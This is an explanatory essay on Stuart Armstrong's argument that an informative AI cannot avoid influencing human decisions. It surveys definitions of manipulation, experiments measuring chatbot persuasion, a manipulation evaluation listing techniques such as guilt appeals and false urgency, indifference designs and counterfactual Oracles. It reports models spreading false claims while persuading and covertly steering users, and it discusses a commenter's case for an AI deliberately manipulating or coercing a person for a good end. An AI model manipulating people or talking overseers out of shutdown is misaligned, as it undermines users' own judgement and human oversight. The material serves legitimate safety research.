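# Stuart Armstrong's argument that an informative AI cannot avoid influencing human choices

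## What did Armstrong argue about knowledge, influence and free will?

Stuart Armstrong, an AI alignment researcher, argued that a capable AI will know how its actions affect people's decisions and often cannot avoid affecting them, so a ban on manipulation has to mean something other than a ban on influence. He made this argument in *Knowledge, manipulation, and free will*, a short essay published on the discussion forum LessWrong on 13 October 2020, and he credits Rebecca Gorman with developing the idea alongside him. The essay concerns a problem in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people want. AI systems that advise people, serve them or answer their questions change what those people do. Alignment researchers would like these systems not to manipulate anyone, but have found it hard to say what that means.

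Influence here means any effect that an AI's action, inaction or answer has on what a person believes, wants or does. Manipulation means objectionable influence on a person's choice, and the dispute is over what makes it objectionable.

The dispute bears on several approaches to building safe AI. In value learning, an AI infers what people want from evidence such as their answers or behaviour, instead of being given a finished reward function, which is a rule that assigns each outcome a number for the AI to maximise. An AI that can change people's answers can change what it learns from them. An Oracle is an AI that can only answer questions, but people read its answers and act on them. A corrigible AI lets people correct it or shut it down without resisting or talking them out of it, which already rules out some uses of persuasion. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard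 method for training chatbots, trains a model to produce outputs that people rate highly, and those outputs can themselves influence the people rating them.

### Petrov's breakfast

On 26 September 1983 Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer on early-warning duty, saw satellites report five nuclear missiles on their way to the Soviet Union. He disobeyed orders and did not pass the report to his superiors. The Soviet policy was launch on warning, meaning retaliation on the strength of a report, before any missile landed, so passing it on could easily have started a nuclear war. Armstrong asks whether Petrov had free will when he made that decision. He declines to settle what free will is and varies the story instead:

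1. The incident as it happened, with the decision in the past.
2. The same incident still under way, with Petrov undecided.
3. The incident over, but with the decision still unknown to us.
4. The incident as it happened, except that we know Petrov would have decided differently if he had eaten eggs that morning instead of porridge.
5. The porridge again, but this time someone gave it to him deliberately, in order to determine his decision.
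6. A gunman holds Petrov hostage and forces him not to pass on the report.

An incident whose outcome we know differs from one whose outcome we have not heard only in our knowledge, and Petrov's freedom should not depend on what somebody else knows. A pending incident differs from a finished one only in time, so if Petrov has free will while he is deciding, we have to say afterwards that he had it. Knowing how a choice came out therefore does not make it any less free.

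The porridge example challenges that intuition. People can accept that a decision had causes of some sort and still feel uneasy when the cause can be named as breakfast. Another online essay, *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, offers a possible explanation. It traces part of our intuitive picture of agents to a feeling that their behaviour is unpredictable by nature, and not just because we lack information. On this account, knowing about the porridge takes away that feeling, even though nothing about Petrov has changed.

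Armstrong calls it manipulation when someone chooses Petrov's porridge in order to fix his decision, though he is puzzled about why the purpose should matter. Somebody had to decide what Petrov ate, and even a Petrov who chose his own breakfast would have chosen from what was available. Armstrong treats the purpose as one more piece of knowledge added to the story. This understates his own example, because the purpose also changes what would have happened if Petrov had been slightly different. With an accidental breakfast, that Petrov might have telephoned in the report. A cook who wanted the report to go unsent would have served him eggs instead, if eggs would have kept him from calling.

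The gunman leaves Petrov with as much free will as before in the thin philosophical sense, since he still has a choice, though it is now between keeping quiet and dying instead of between reporting and not reporting. Something has still plainly gone wrong, and Armstrong infers that the freedom people care about depends partly on their circumstances and not only on what goes on inside them. He calls this case coercion, which he defines as influence by narrowing a person's options. He thinks coercion is easier to define than manipulation, because people generally feel their options narrowing, and he expects any reasonably aligned AI to avoid coercion. If the options narrow without the person noticing, he counts the case as manipulation, so all the hard examples fall under manipulation.

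### The premises

Armstrong then puts a butler AI in charge of the breakfast. He lists three things that we must accept about it, and two more claims come from the paragraph before his list. Set out in order, the argument runs:

1. A capable AI will probably know in advance what a person will decide in certain circumstances.
2. It will also know how to influence that decision.
3. In many circumstances it has to influence the decision, because both acting and not acting have effects. The butler gives Petrov breakfast or lets him go hungry, and hunger has consequences too.
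4. Restricting the AI's knowledge to prevent this would be foolish.
5. Knowing about an effect does not by itself turn an action into manipulation.
6. So "do not manipulate" cannot mean "do not influence".

Armstrong's argument relies mainly on the butler example. If all influence were manipulation, the butler would break a ban on manipulation whatever it did in the kitchen. The argument also assumes, though Armstrong doesn't say so, that such a ban should be one an AI can obey. That seems fair for a rule meant to guide design.

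Armstrong argues that a butler is not manipulating Petrov if it serves him eggs without knowing how they will affect his judgement. If the butler then learns what eggs do and serves the same meal, Armstrong sees no reason why the knowledge alone should make this manipulation. He does not explain why restricting the butler's knowledge would be foolish, but one reason is that a butler that cannot foresee how food affects people also cannot avoid serving food they are allergic to.

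Armstrong claims only that the AI will likely foresee some human decisions, and a butler that is right about the eggs nine times out of ten still faces the same problem. His argument is therefore compatible with Deery and Nahmias's claim, in *Why the Manipulation Argument Fails*, that determinism does not make perfect prediction possible in any world with laws of nature like ours. They are replying to the Manipulation Argument, which holds that a person whose actions follow from prior causes is no freer than one whom a clever designer has set up to act in a certain way.

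### From breakfast to information

The argument does not depend on food. Suppose someone asks an AI assistant whether to take a job in another city. The assistant can open with the salary or with the rent. It can offer three considerations or thirty. It can decline to answer, and then the person decides on the basis of whatever they believed already. Every version may be true, and they may lead to different decisions. Ignorance is an even worse remedy here than in the kitchen, because an AI that explains things well has to anticipate how a reader will take a sentence, and the same skill would let it steer the reader. (Armstrong had argued in 2019 that no boundary separates manipulation from explanation, a stronger claim that needs its own examination.)

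There is now a good deal of evidence that information from AI changes people's opinions. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults each talk with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political position on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers told the models to persuade, randomly assigned each conversation one of eight strategies, and compared the results with a control group that had no persuasive conversation. Models told only to be as persuasive as possible moved opinion by 8.3 points. Models told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved it by 10.6 points, more than with storytelling, moral appeals or any other strategy. Each additional checkable claim was associated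 with about 0.3 points more persuasion. For one model, GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained a month later.

Fact-checking rated 81% of the claims accurate overall, but for one version of GPT-4o the share fell from 78% to 62% when it was told to use facts. The false claims do not seem to explain why the models were persuasive, since telling a model to fabricate information did not make it more persuasive.

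One part of the study comes close to the deliberate porridge example. The researchers trained a second model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much each possible reply would shift a person's view. At every turn, the system generated at least a dozen candidate replies and sent the one with the highest predicted shift. Among open-source models, this increased persuasion by 2.3 points. A machine can therefore already predict the effect of its words well enough to become more persuasive by using those predictions to choose its replies, which is what Armstrong's second premise requires. But the gain is an average over thousands of people, and achieving it is much easier than predicting what one person, such as Petrov, will do.

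Those models were instructed to persuade, so they differ from an AI butler whose only goal is to serve breakfast. Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) tested a closer case in *DeliberationBench*. They asked 4,088 Americans to treat a model as a discussion partner on policy proposals, without instructing the model to persuade anyone. About 44% of those who discussed policy said afterwards that the conversation had changed their views, and their measured opinions shifted more than those of a control group that chatted about travel. The shifts were smaller than in experiments where models were instructed to persuade. They also tended to run in the same direction as the shifts among earlier groups of citizens who had heard balanced evidence and deliberated together, which suggests that influence is not the same as manipulation.

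Armstrong's argument is about decisions, and opinions are only a proxy for them. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, measured whether people signed real petitions under their own names. In their second experiment, a conversation with an AI raised signing by 19.7 percentage points. Supplying information about the issue had been among the best strategies for changing attitudes. It was the weakest of the eight they tried for getting people to sign, but it still raised signing by 16.2 points.

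These effects were measured in paid participants who gave a chatbot their full attention, and they fade. When Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, went back to participants five to ten months later, an initial shift of 12.9 points had shrunk to 1.9. In a field experiment, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Kalla (2026) gave some of 3,160 participants a chatbot that quietly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. After eight weeks their attitudes had moved by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 after a single openly persuasive conversation. These results don't refute Armstrong's premise, because he claims that influence will occur without specifying how large it will be. But they don't support reading him as predicting that ordinary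 use of an AI will override people's judgement.

### Stronger readings of the post

Under the post, one commenter wrote that there is no real way to eliminate manipulation "in a very broad sense", because the AI and the human are causally connected and every action the AI takes will change the human somehow. In the terms used here, this is a claim about influence, and Armstrong would agree with it. The commenter also suspected that judging whether manipulation has taken place requires first choosing which changes in a person's behaviour matter, which resembles the unsolved problem of specifying human values. This suspicion may well be right, but neither Armstrong's premises nor the comment proves it.

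Neither of them shows that manipulation itself is unavoidable. That would require showing that every option the AI has is objectionable, and the breakfast example suggests otherwise. A butler that serves Petrov porridge because he likes it has influenced him but done nothing wrong.

### Foresight, blame and indifference

Another commenter disputed the premise that knowledge alone does not create manipulation. The commenter argued that someone who gives a child what looks like a water pistol but fires a chemical round is responsible for any deaths, even though the child freely pulled the trigger. The better that person can foresee a death, the further the charge moves from negligence towards murder. By the same logic, someone who serves eggs believing that they will cause a launch is to blame for the launch.

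The commenter is right about blame, but being to blame for an outcome is different from manipulating a person. A butler who has only eggs in the house and reluctantly serves them to Petrov may have done something terrible by not letting him go hungry, but he did not choose the meal for its effect on Petrov's mind. Armstrong can keep his premise, but the recommendation he bases on it is a problem. He recommends an AI that foresees its effect on a decision and ignores that effect. If the decision is whether to start a nuclear war, this looks much like the recklessness the commenter had in mind.

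To a third commenter, serving the porridge on purpose sounded like something an aligned AI should do, as did taking Petrov hostage if there was no better way to save people's lives. The commenter pointed out that we hire therapists, fitness instructors and teachers to change us for the better, and asked why we shouldn't let an AI do the same. Armstrong granted that saving the world is "a clearly positive case", but said that some people, himself included, value a certain level of non-manipulation, and that he was trying to make sense of that instinct. He also gave two technical reasons against manipulation, which were that corrigibility requires avoiding it and that it combines poorly with value learning. These are better grounds than the instinct, because an AI allowed to steer people for their own good could steer the answers it is supposed to learn from, or talk its operators out of switching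 it off.

A commenter made a milder proposal, that the butler might take its influence into account but tell Petrov what it knows about breakfast, so that he can resist the effect if he does not endorse it. An experiment with 1,500 British participants, reported in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), lends this some support. A label reading "AI-generated" made no appreciable difference to how far a chatbot persuaded them, but disclosing its intent to persuade reduced the effect. The commenter conceded that explanation is of limited help when the AI is far more intelligent than the person.

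Armstrong's own answer was indifference, a design in which the AI knows how it affects a person's decision but gives that effect no weight when it chooses. His premises do not require this design. They rule out one meaning of "do not manipulate" but leave several others possible, including the talkative butler, and he wrote only that non-manipulation "seems to require a form of indifference". He ended by saying that it would be important to define exactly what this means, but he did not define it. He left open, for example, whether the butler should disregard only Petrov's decision or also the war that might follow from it.

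## Can manipulation be told apart from honest explanation?

In a 2019 LessWrong post, Armstrong argued that no boundary separates manipulation from honest explanation, because a good explainer and a good manipulator behave alike. Suppose an AI that is entirely on your side, and much more intelligent than you, is trying to tell you something important. It will simplify, leaving out details that don't matter and some that arguably do. It will stress whatever helps you understand and play down whatever would only confuse you. A clever manipulator does all of this too, so you can't tell them apart by their techniques alone.

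Truthfulness doesn't separate manipulation from honest explanation either. Someone who wants to keep you off a plane can tell you about recent crashes that really happened, an example from *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023). Armstrong added that even an AI that tells you every true fact can manipulate you by choosing their order. The AI has to choose some order, but that doesn't excuse choosing one to exploit you. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) draws an analogy to a man on a crowded subway train, who cannot help bumping into people but may not deliberately bump a rival out of the door.

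That left Armstrong with only one way to tell manipulation from honest explanation, which was whether the listener ends up with a better understanding. He saw two problems with this test. Understanding is hard to measure, and rewarding an AI for producing it means rewarding the AI for putting people into particular mental states. People usually object to manipulation because of the methods used, but this test depends only on the result.

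A commenter objected that by this reasoning teachers manipulate their pupils, and that teachers measure understanding well enough. Armstrong answered that some religious groups regard secular schooling as indoctrination, so we have to use some of our own values to judge what counts as manipulation. He thought that explanation could be defined, but he was not confident about "explanation with no manipulation". The teacher is still a good counterexample to part of his argument, because aiming to change somebody's mental state isn't enough to make influence objectionable. The danger in rewarding an AI for such changes is that it may find ways to raise the measured score that no teacher would use.

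Armstrong expected most AI designs to have some reason to manipulate people. An AI may need them to do something, and even a friendly one will care whether they are happy. He offered two partial remedies. Designers could ban certain extreme practices, which would help most if the AI's abilities were limited. They could also bring the AI's values closer to ours, so that it would have less need to manipulate and would manipulate less egregiously.

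The ban relies on people being able to recognise extreme cases without a sharp boundary, just as they can recognise a bald man without knowing how many hairs make the difference. The other remedy is harder to use because it requires progress on the problem that makes manipulation worrying. In the comments, Armstrong took a milder position than in the post. He agreed that such concepts depend partly on human values, but thought defining them does not require a full account of those values.

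### True information that leaves the listener worse off

The post was a reply to a question from the AI researcher David Krueger. He responded that better understanding, even if we could measure it, would not rule out manipulation. In his example, a listener chooses between two options, believing that the first pays 1 on average and the second pays 2. The actual averages are 1/2 and 2/3. The listener is too optimistic about both options but ranks them correctly, and so picks the second and receives 2/3 on average.

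Now someone shows the listener plenty of genuine data about the second option and none about the first. The listener's estimate for the second option falls to about 2/3, while the estimate for the first stays at 1. The listener therefore switches to the first option and receives 1/2, losing 2/3 − 1/2 = 1/6.

All the data were true, and the listener's beliefs became much more accurate, with the total error in the two estimates falling from 11/6 to 1/2. Krueger thought that doing this intentionally should count as manipulation. The loss depends on how often the listener chooses. Somebody who could keep trying the first option would discover that it yields only 1/2 and switch back, but people don't get many tries at choosing an operation or a career.

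Another commenter suggested that an AI could select facts by their expected value to the listener. Krueger pointed out that information never has a negative expected value when calculated from the listener's own beliefs, so an AI using this measure could not identify the harmful data in his example. An AI that knew the real payoffs could instead calculate the real effect on the listener. This would give the right answer in his example, but only because the example states in numbers what the listener wants.

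Krueger replied more generally that Armstrong had shown only that naive definitions of manipulation fail. He found it plausible that a good definition exists, but equally plausible that none does, that it is too complex to grasp, or that the word covers several conflicting ideas. He is right that a few failed attempts prove very little, and people have since proposed better definitions.

### Definitions and the cases they get wrong

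A commenter on *Knowledge, manipulation, and free will* proposed looking at what would have happened if the person had wanted something else. If you ask an AI to help you choose a pair of shoes and you would end up with blue ones no matter what you liked to begin with, it is probably manipulating you. An AI that isn't manipulating you adds to your knowledge and lets your choice depend on your preferences.

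Another commenter answered with the example of a seller who tells people that only blue shoes are in stock. Every buyer goes home with blue shoes, so the definition counts this as manipulation, even though the seller may be telling the truth. The definition also misses some manipulation. If an AI flatters most customers into buying blue shoes but fails with those who hate the colour, the outcome still depends on taste, so the definition doesn't count the flattery as manipulation. However, the definition hardly requires anyone to judge what is good for the buyer, and its proposer offered it only as a helpful way of thinking.

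Carroll and colleagues found that definitions of manipulation draw on incentives, intent, covertness and harm. Each has problems as a test for manipulation.

An AI has an incentive to influence people if doing so would increase its reward in training. Having this incentive doesn't by itself make an AI manipulative. A program that orders mathematics exercises to help pupils learn has an incentive to change what they believe, and it would be useless without one. An incentive isn't necessary for manipulation either, because an untrained system with random settings could produce a manipulative message by chance.

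Carroll and colleagues say a system has intent if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour serves some objective. This definition is meant to exclude accidents, such as a system trying something harmful once while exploring at random. But a language model can learn guilt trips from the novels in its training data and repeat one without planning anything, and the person it is talking to may feel just as guilty as if it had been planned. Researchers also don't agree on how to measure intent in a machine.

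Carroll and colleagues think that manipulation probably requires covertness, meaning that people are to some degree unaware of how a system is trying to change them. On their view, people who know about the influence are being persuaded if they accept it and coerced if they don't. Nagging is a problem for this view. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, a teenager who nags for a new phone hides nothing, but we commonly call nagging manipulative. It isn't coercion in the sense of narrowing options, since the parent can still say no.

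Harm also fails as a test, because manipulation can benefit its target. The encyclopedia's example is a man who manipulates a friend into sticking to her decision to leave an abusive partner. He may be justified, but an honest way of helping her would have been better. A test for harm also needs a baseline, such as how the person would have changed without the AI. Carroll and colleagues ask what follows if people's politics would have drifted left or right anyway. Somebody then has to decide whether to use that drift as the baseline.

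Of the four criteria, only harm openly requires a value judgment. Incentives and intent are questions of fact, even if they are hard to answer. Covertness is mostly factual too, but because few people understand how any AI system works, someone must still decide which kinds of ignorance matter.

Tarsney (2024), in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, tried to keep outsiders' values out of the definition of manipulation by relying on the judgment of the person affected. He calls a statement manipulative if it tends to move people away from the choice they would endorse in "semi-ideal" conditions, meaning that someone has shown them every relevant piece of information humanity has and given them enough time to think it over. He does not assume that they reason well, because deciding what good reasoning would lead them to choose would invite paternalism.

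This definition fits the earlier examples well. Krueger's listener would endorse the second option if given data on both, so the one-sided data count as manipulative. A customer who knows that the shop has only blue shoes can endorse buying them. The definition also does not depend on the speaker's mental states, which makes it suitable for machines whose mental states are in dispute.

Tarsney's definition gets well-meant manipulation wrong, at least by ordinary standards. Suppose an AI exaggerates the dangers of smoking until a smoker quits, and the smoker would have endorsed quitting after reading all the evidence. By this definition the AI has not manipulated the smoker's choice, though it may still have deceived them about the risks, which Tarsney defines separately. But an honest adviser whose simplified explanation tends to lead people astray does count as manipulative. Tarsney accepts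 this focus on effects because he wants to hold AI to a stricter standard than we hold each other.

Armstrong's point about order raises a deeper problem for Tarsney's definition, because somebody has to present all that information to the person in some sequence, and the sequence may affect what they endorse. The definition therefore needs a fair presentation to compare the AI's statement with. Deciding what is relevant and fair requires some judgment, but much less than a full theory of human values. Tarsney suggests measuring people's choices at the start, after the AI's statement, and under the best approximation of semi-ideal conditions. He estimates that testing a single model would take thousands of hours of human work.

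A simpler test, asking people afterwards whether they approve of how they have changed, fails because a successfully brainwashed person is glad to have been brainwashed, as AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes observes in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*. One of his commenters described a proposal from ARC Theory, an alignment research group, that tries to avoid this problem. Roughly, the AI acts only if the person's possible future selves approve on the whole, including the selves from futures in which it acted differently. Suppose an advertisement could make anyone who saw it want a world full of paperclips. The self who saw it would approve, but most of the others would hate the result, so the AI would not show it. Someone still has to choose how much weight each future self gets and which ones to disregard, and that choice again depends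 on values.

### Does the concept depend on free will?

In his May 2026 essay, Byrnes goes beyond criticizing particular definitions of manipulation. He suspects that it has no precise definition useful for building safe AI, because our idea of it rests on a mistaken picture of free will.

We intuitively treat a person's will as if nothing caused it. If we can trace Ahmed's action back to his own will, we say he acted freely. If he pressed a button because Bob lied about what it does, we trace the action to Bob's will and say that Bob manipulated him. But people's desires have causes too, as with Petrov's porridge, and the better an observer can predict someone from those causes, the less sense it makes to ask whose will an action came from. A very capable AI might come to see a person as one more system that responds predictably to influence.

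Byrnes therefore warns that an AI with a strong goal and a desire not to manipulate might gradually shift people's norms towards its goal while seeing each step as helpful advice. He compares it to people who are good at influencing others, who tend to do so freely while thinking of it as counsel, inspiration or leadership.

One commenter replied that deception can be described without assuming free will. A person and an AI each have preferences. The AI communicates falsehoods or partial truths that predictably give the person false beliefs, and the person acts on them in a way that serves the AI's preferences. This description holds even if every step in it is caused. Krueger's example supports the same reply, because the selected data would still cause the listener a loss of 1/6 if an observer could predict the listener perfectly, and better prediction makes that loss easier to calculate.

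However, both descriptions take the person's preferences as given. Byrnes is mainly concerned with influence on the preferences themselves, and in that case there may be no settled goal to measure a loss against. His argument is therefore much stronger for an AI that changes what somebody wants out of life than for one that lies about a button.

One commenter pointed to therapy and life coaching as clear cases, arguing that people's consent turns what might have been manipulation into guidance. Another doubted that such cases are common enough to rely on, since some people agree to coaching and later feel that the coach manipulated them. Consent is therefore an imperfect test, but some cases are still clear.

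John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, gave a reason to expect that a precise definition does exist. He argued that general intelligence probably works by splitting a problem into smaller ones and handing each to a part of the system. Any part could do its job better by taking over the others, but if the parts did this all the time, the system could not solve complicated problems. So any working general intelligence must have some way of stopping its parts from manipulating one another, and there may be one natural way to do it.

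Wentworth called his argument frustratingly non-constructive, because it suggests that a solution exists without showing what it is. Byrnes doubted that minds have such separate parts. He argued that someone drying a sweater to wear that evening keeps the evening in mind throughout, so no part has to restrain itself. Wentworth answered that people often do get caught up in a subgoal and forget what it was for.

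Even if Wentworth is right about minds, his solution may not apply to an AI and a person. The parts of a mind serve a larger task, which determines what each part should do. When an AI talks with someone who is still working out what they want, there may be no larger task to determine which changes count as interference.

### Where developers draw the line

Some philosophers think manipulation has no exact definition and doesn't need one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Shlomo Cohen, who regards manipulation as a matter of degree with no clear boundary. It also cites Anne Barnhill, who argues that for many practical purposes it is more useful to identify the feature of an influence that people object to. AI developers have largely taken this practical approach, and the features they identify are mostly methods of influence.

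Google DeepMind researchers tested the company's Gemini 3 Pro model for manipulation. Their paper, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), defines manipulation as persuasion that bypasses or weakens people's capacity to reason, for instance by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information. They treat manipulation as a harm in itself, whether or not it succeeds, and measure its effects separately. One of their reasons is that, before release, developers can observe what a model does more reliably than what will happen to its users.

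The researchers ran nine studies with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, on public policy, investments and health supplements. Participants rated their view on a scale from 0 to 100, discussed the subject with the model for at least five turns, and rated it again. The researchers gave the model a hidden goal, such as winning support for a policy. In some conversations they also told it to use manipulative techniques. In others they left out that instruction and told it not to deceive anyone or invent misinformation. A control group read one-sided information cards instead of talking to the model. Participants could then act on their views, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of a bonus payment.

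For the policy conversations, the researchers used a second language model to look for eight techniques:

- appeals to guilt
- appeals to fear
- maligning other people or groups
- making people doubt their surroundings
- making people doubt their own perception
- false promises
- pressure to conform
- false urgency or scarcity

At least one appeared in 30.3% of the model's responses when it had instructions to manipulate, and in 8.8% when it did not.

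More manipulation did not reliably produce more influence. On public policy, both versions of the model changed minds more often than the cards did, with no significant difference between them. On investments, the instruction to manipulate helped to strengthen views that people already held or were neutral about, but not to reverse opposing views. On health, the instruction did help to reverse opposing views. Appeals to guilt and fear correlated with less change in people's views, while maligning others correlated with more. These correlations don't establish causation, since the model may have appealed to guilt when somebody was already resisting.

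The eight techniques do not include selective emphasis, which is central to Armstrong's argument. The model argued for one side in every conversation, in pursuit of a hidden goal. Even so, when it was not instructed to manipulate, more than nine in ten of its responses contained none of the eight techniques. The evaluation therefore detects fairly blatant manipulation, the kind that Armstrong thought we could ban, but does not count his harder case.

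The law can test both the means of influence and its outcome. As Akbulut and colleagues note, the European Union's AI Act prohibits subliminal techniques and the exploitation of vulnerabilities only where they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm.

OpenAI addresses selective emphasis in its Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. In *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, OpenAI wrote that its models should help users make their own best decisions and avoid "steering users with an agenda". According to Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI’s New Model Spec Update*, that version barred models from steering users through selective emphasis and required them to present all relevant viewpoints. It also barred developers from having a model pretend to be neutral while secretly promoting an agenda.

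A rule against hidden agendas depends on why the model emphasises something, so it can allow an explainer to simplify. A rule about relevant viewpoints requires the model to decide what is relevant. If somebody is weighing a job in another city, that depends on what they care about.

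## Can an AI or an Oracle know how it will sway us and ignore it?

Armstrong did not define the indifference he recommended, but *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) describes a design that comes close to it. The paper calls a part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to specify what we want from it and easy to damage it deliberately. A person's political beliefs are delicate because few people would trust an AI company to specify what its users should believe, and someone who tried to distort those beliefs might well succeed.

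Leaving such beliefs out of the reward function doesn't protect them, because changing them may still help the AI get something else. For example, a recommendation system rewarded for clicks can get more of them by making its users' tastes more predictable. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt and colleagues (2021) introduced the term "instrumental control incentive" for cases like this, where changing something is a way for an AI to get more reward.

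Farquhar and colleagues remove the incentive by changing how the AI scores its options. Let U(a, z) be the reward if the AI takes action a and the person ends up in state z, and let z(a) be the state that action a would lead to. An ordinary AI chooses the action with the highest U(a, z(a)). The indifferent AI chooses the action with the highest U(a, z(d)), where d is a default action, so it scores every action as if the person would end up in the state that d leads to. The AI can still predict how it will affect the person, but the prediction doesn't affect the score.

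### Petrov's breakfast in numbers

In a constructed example, eggs score 5 for taste and porridge scores 3. Petrov will pass on the report if he eats eggs but not if he eats porridge, and the AI assigns a value of 100 to his not passing it on. His decision about the report is the delicate state.

| | Eggs | Porridge | The butler serves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary AI | 5 | 3 + 100 = 103 | Porridge |
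| Indifferent AI, porridge as default | 5 + 100 = 105 | 3 + 100 = 103 | Eggs |
| Indifferent AI, eggs as default | 5 | 3 | Eggs |

The indifferent butler knows that eggs will lead Petrov to report, and it serves them anyway because they taste better. The default adds the same amount to both meals, so it doesn't affect the choice here.

Armstrong left open whether the butler should also disregard the war that might follow. This design disregards the war as far as it depends on Petrov's decision. It would still count a war that breakfast started in any other way, such as through a kitchen fire that reached the launch controls.

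The default can matter when the butler has more to decide. Suppose it can also send people to a shelter when it serves breakfast, which is worth the trouble only if the report goes out. With porridge as the default, the butler plans as if there will be no report, so it serves the eggs and leaves everyone at home. Once Petrov has reported, the butler can treat the report as a fact and respond, if there is still time.

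Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the same behaviour with an AI trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round earns 1 point. The short way earns 10, but a person is blocking it. An ordinary AI pushes the person into the river and takes the short way. An indifferent AI takes the long way, but if the person falls in by accident, it takes the short way. It has no incentive to push the person in or pull them out.

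Indifference is different from trying to leave people unchanged, because an indifferent AI is not penalised for telling people facts. If the butler were instead heavily penalised for altering Petrov's decision, and porridge were the default, it would serve porridge to avoid the penalty. In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, Byrnes discusses a similar stopgap from Max Harms, another alignment researcher, who would penalise an AI for changing people's values at all compared with doing nothing. Byrnes objected that even plain facts can change what somebody wants, though he later conceded that he may have overstated the problem.

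### Should the butler let the report go out?

The indifferent butler has, by its own figures, given up 100 points to gain 2. This supports the commenter on *Knowledge, manipulation, and free will* who thought that an aligned AI should serve the porridge on purpose. The commenter also cited banning lead, which they credited with halving crime, as influence that helps people make better decisions. But removing lead improves people's judgement in general, whereas choosing Petrov's porridge settles one particular decision for him.

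Making the butler only partly indifferent doesn't help much. If it gave its effect on Petrov a weight of w, porridge would score 3 + 100w against 5 for eggs, so the butler would choose porridge again at any weight above 0.02. Another commenter suggested weighing people's ability to make their own choices against their ability to get what they want. The AI would then usually leave people's choices alone but would still manipulate Petrov to save the world. This gives the answer most people want in Petrov's case, but it relies on the AI to judge when the stakes are high enough.

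The best argument for complete indifference is that the 100 could be a mistake. A badly designed reward function might assign the same value to something terrible, and an ordinary AI would steer Petrov towards that too. An indifferent butler would still choose breakfast for its taste. Indifference therefore makes most sense while we don't trust an AI's values, and we lose more by it as those values improve.

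The milder proposal, that the butler should tell Petrov what breakfast will do to him, would reduce this loss. But an indifferent butler has no reason to tell him, because the main benefit would be a better decision, and the butler ignores its effect on his decisions. If the eggs cool while it talks and lose one point of taste, telling him scores 104 and staying silent scores 105. Designers would have to require the warning as a separate rule. That rule would work well with indifference, since an indifferent butler also has no reason to slant the warning.

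### Side effects that serve the AI's goal

An AI that gains nothing by influencing people can still influence them. Farquhar and colleagues tested their design on a simulated recommendation system whose users become more interested in whatever they see. Making the system indifferent to users' tastes slowed the change in those tastes and left its accuracy about the same. But the tastes still changed, and even random recommendations changed them somewhat.

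The design is therefore safe only if the delicate state is also "stable", meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to harm it. The researchers compare such a state to a puzzle box, which comes apart when pressed in the right places but survives fumbling. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since most people already cope with influences from many directions, but they consider proving stability an open problem. Designers must also make an ethical judgment about which states are delicate. When the AI acts over more than one step, experiments alone generally can't determine the scores the design needs, so designers have to rely on simulations or further assumptions.

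Some side effects are systematic. If the material a user would find most interesting would also radicalise them, a system that looks only for interesting material will radicalise them as reliably as one that aims to. Farquhar and colleagues connect this problem to Armstrong and Gorman (2021), who showed in *Counterfactual control incentives* that an AI may systematically influence a state that is correlated with its goal, even if it has no incentive to do so.

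Their example is a mobile game that chooses opponents for a new player. The game can make money by matching the player with a stronger opponent who carries an expensive weapon. The player loses, blames the loss on the weapon and buys one. To prevent this, the designers have the system predict purchases as if the player's ranking of the weapons had not changed. This works if the choice is between a plain sword and an equally good but flashier and more expensive one. The player learns about swords in either match and, with the original ranking, would buy the cheaper sword, so the system gains nothing by showing off the expensive one.

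This approach can fail if the expensive weapon is a mace. Watching an opponent use a mace makes the player think more highly of maces, but it also teaches the player how to use one. The system has no data on players who learned about maces without coming to prefer them, so either the new preference or the new knowledge could explain the purchase. If the system attributes the purchase to knowledge, it will predict that the player would buy the mace even with their old preferences, and it will keep promoting the mace as if its objective had not been changed.

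In the comments, the researchers behind the incentive concept agreed that an AI without a control incentive may still influence people as a side effect. They had added the word "instrumental" to the term to make this clearer. Armstrong replied that the danger was greater, because the AI can learn to behave as if it were specifically manipulating people.

Another commenter showed that the design can still do some good. Suppose a website suggests five posts in a row, and readers leave at the first one they don't click. They have a 50% chance of clicking each cat post. They have a 40% chance of clicking the first panda post, but those who click it become panda enthusiasts and click all the rest. Panda posts therefore get 2 clicks on average, and cat posts get about 0.97. An indifferent system doesn't count the change in readers' tastes, so it predicts only about 0.66 clicks for pandas and shows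 cats. The commenter preferred to say that such designs suppress an incentive rather than remove it.

### An Oracle that gains nothing from its readers

An Oracle only answers questions, but its answers influence people. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) assumed a worst case in which at least one possible answer would lead people to release the Oracle, and release would earn it the highest possible reward. They then looked for a way to make that answer worthless to the Oracle.

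Their counterfactual Oracle earns reward only when nobody reads its answer. With some small probability, an event E occurs and the answer stays hidden. An automatic system waits to see what happens in the world and scores the answer. If E does not occur, the Oracle receives nothing and shuts down, and only then do people read what it wrote. Its reward is

R = I_E · S(F, o)

where F is the quantity it has to predict, o is its answer, and I_E is 1 if E occurs and 0 otherwise. S is a proper scoring rule, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the expected value of F. One such rule is −(F − o)².

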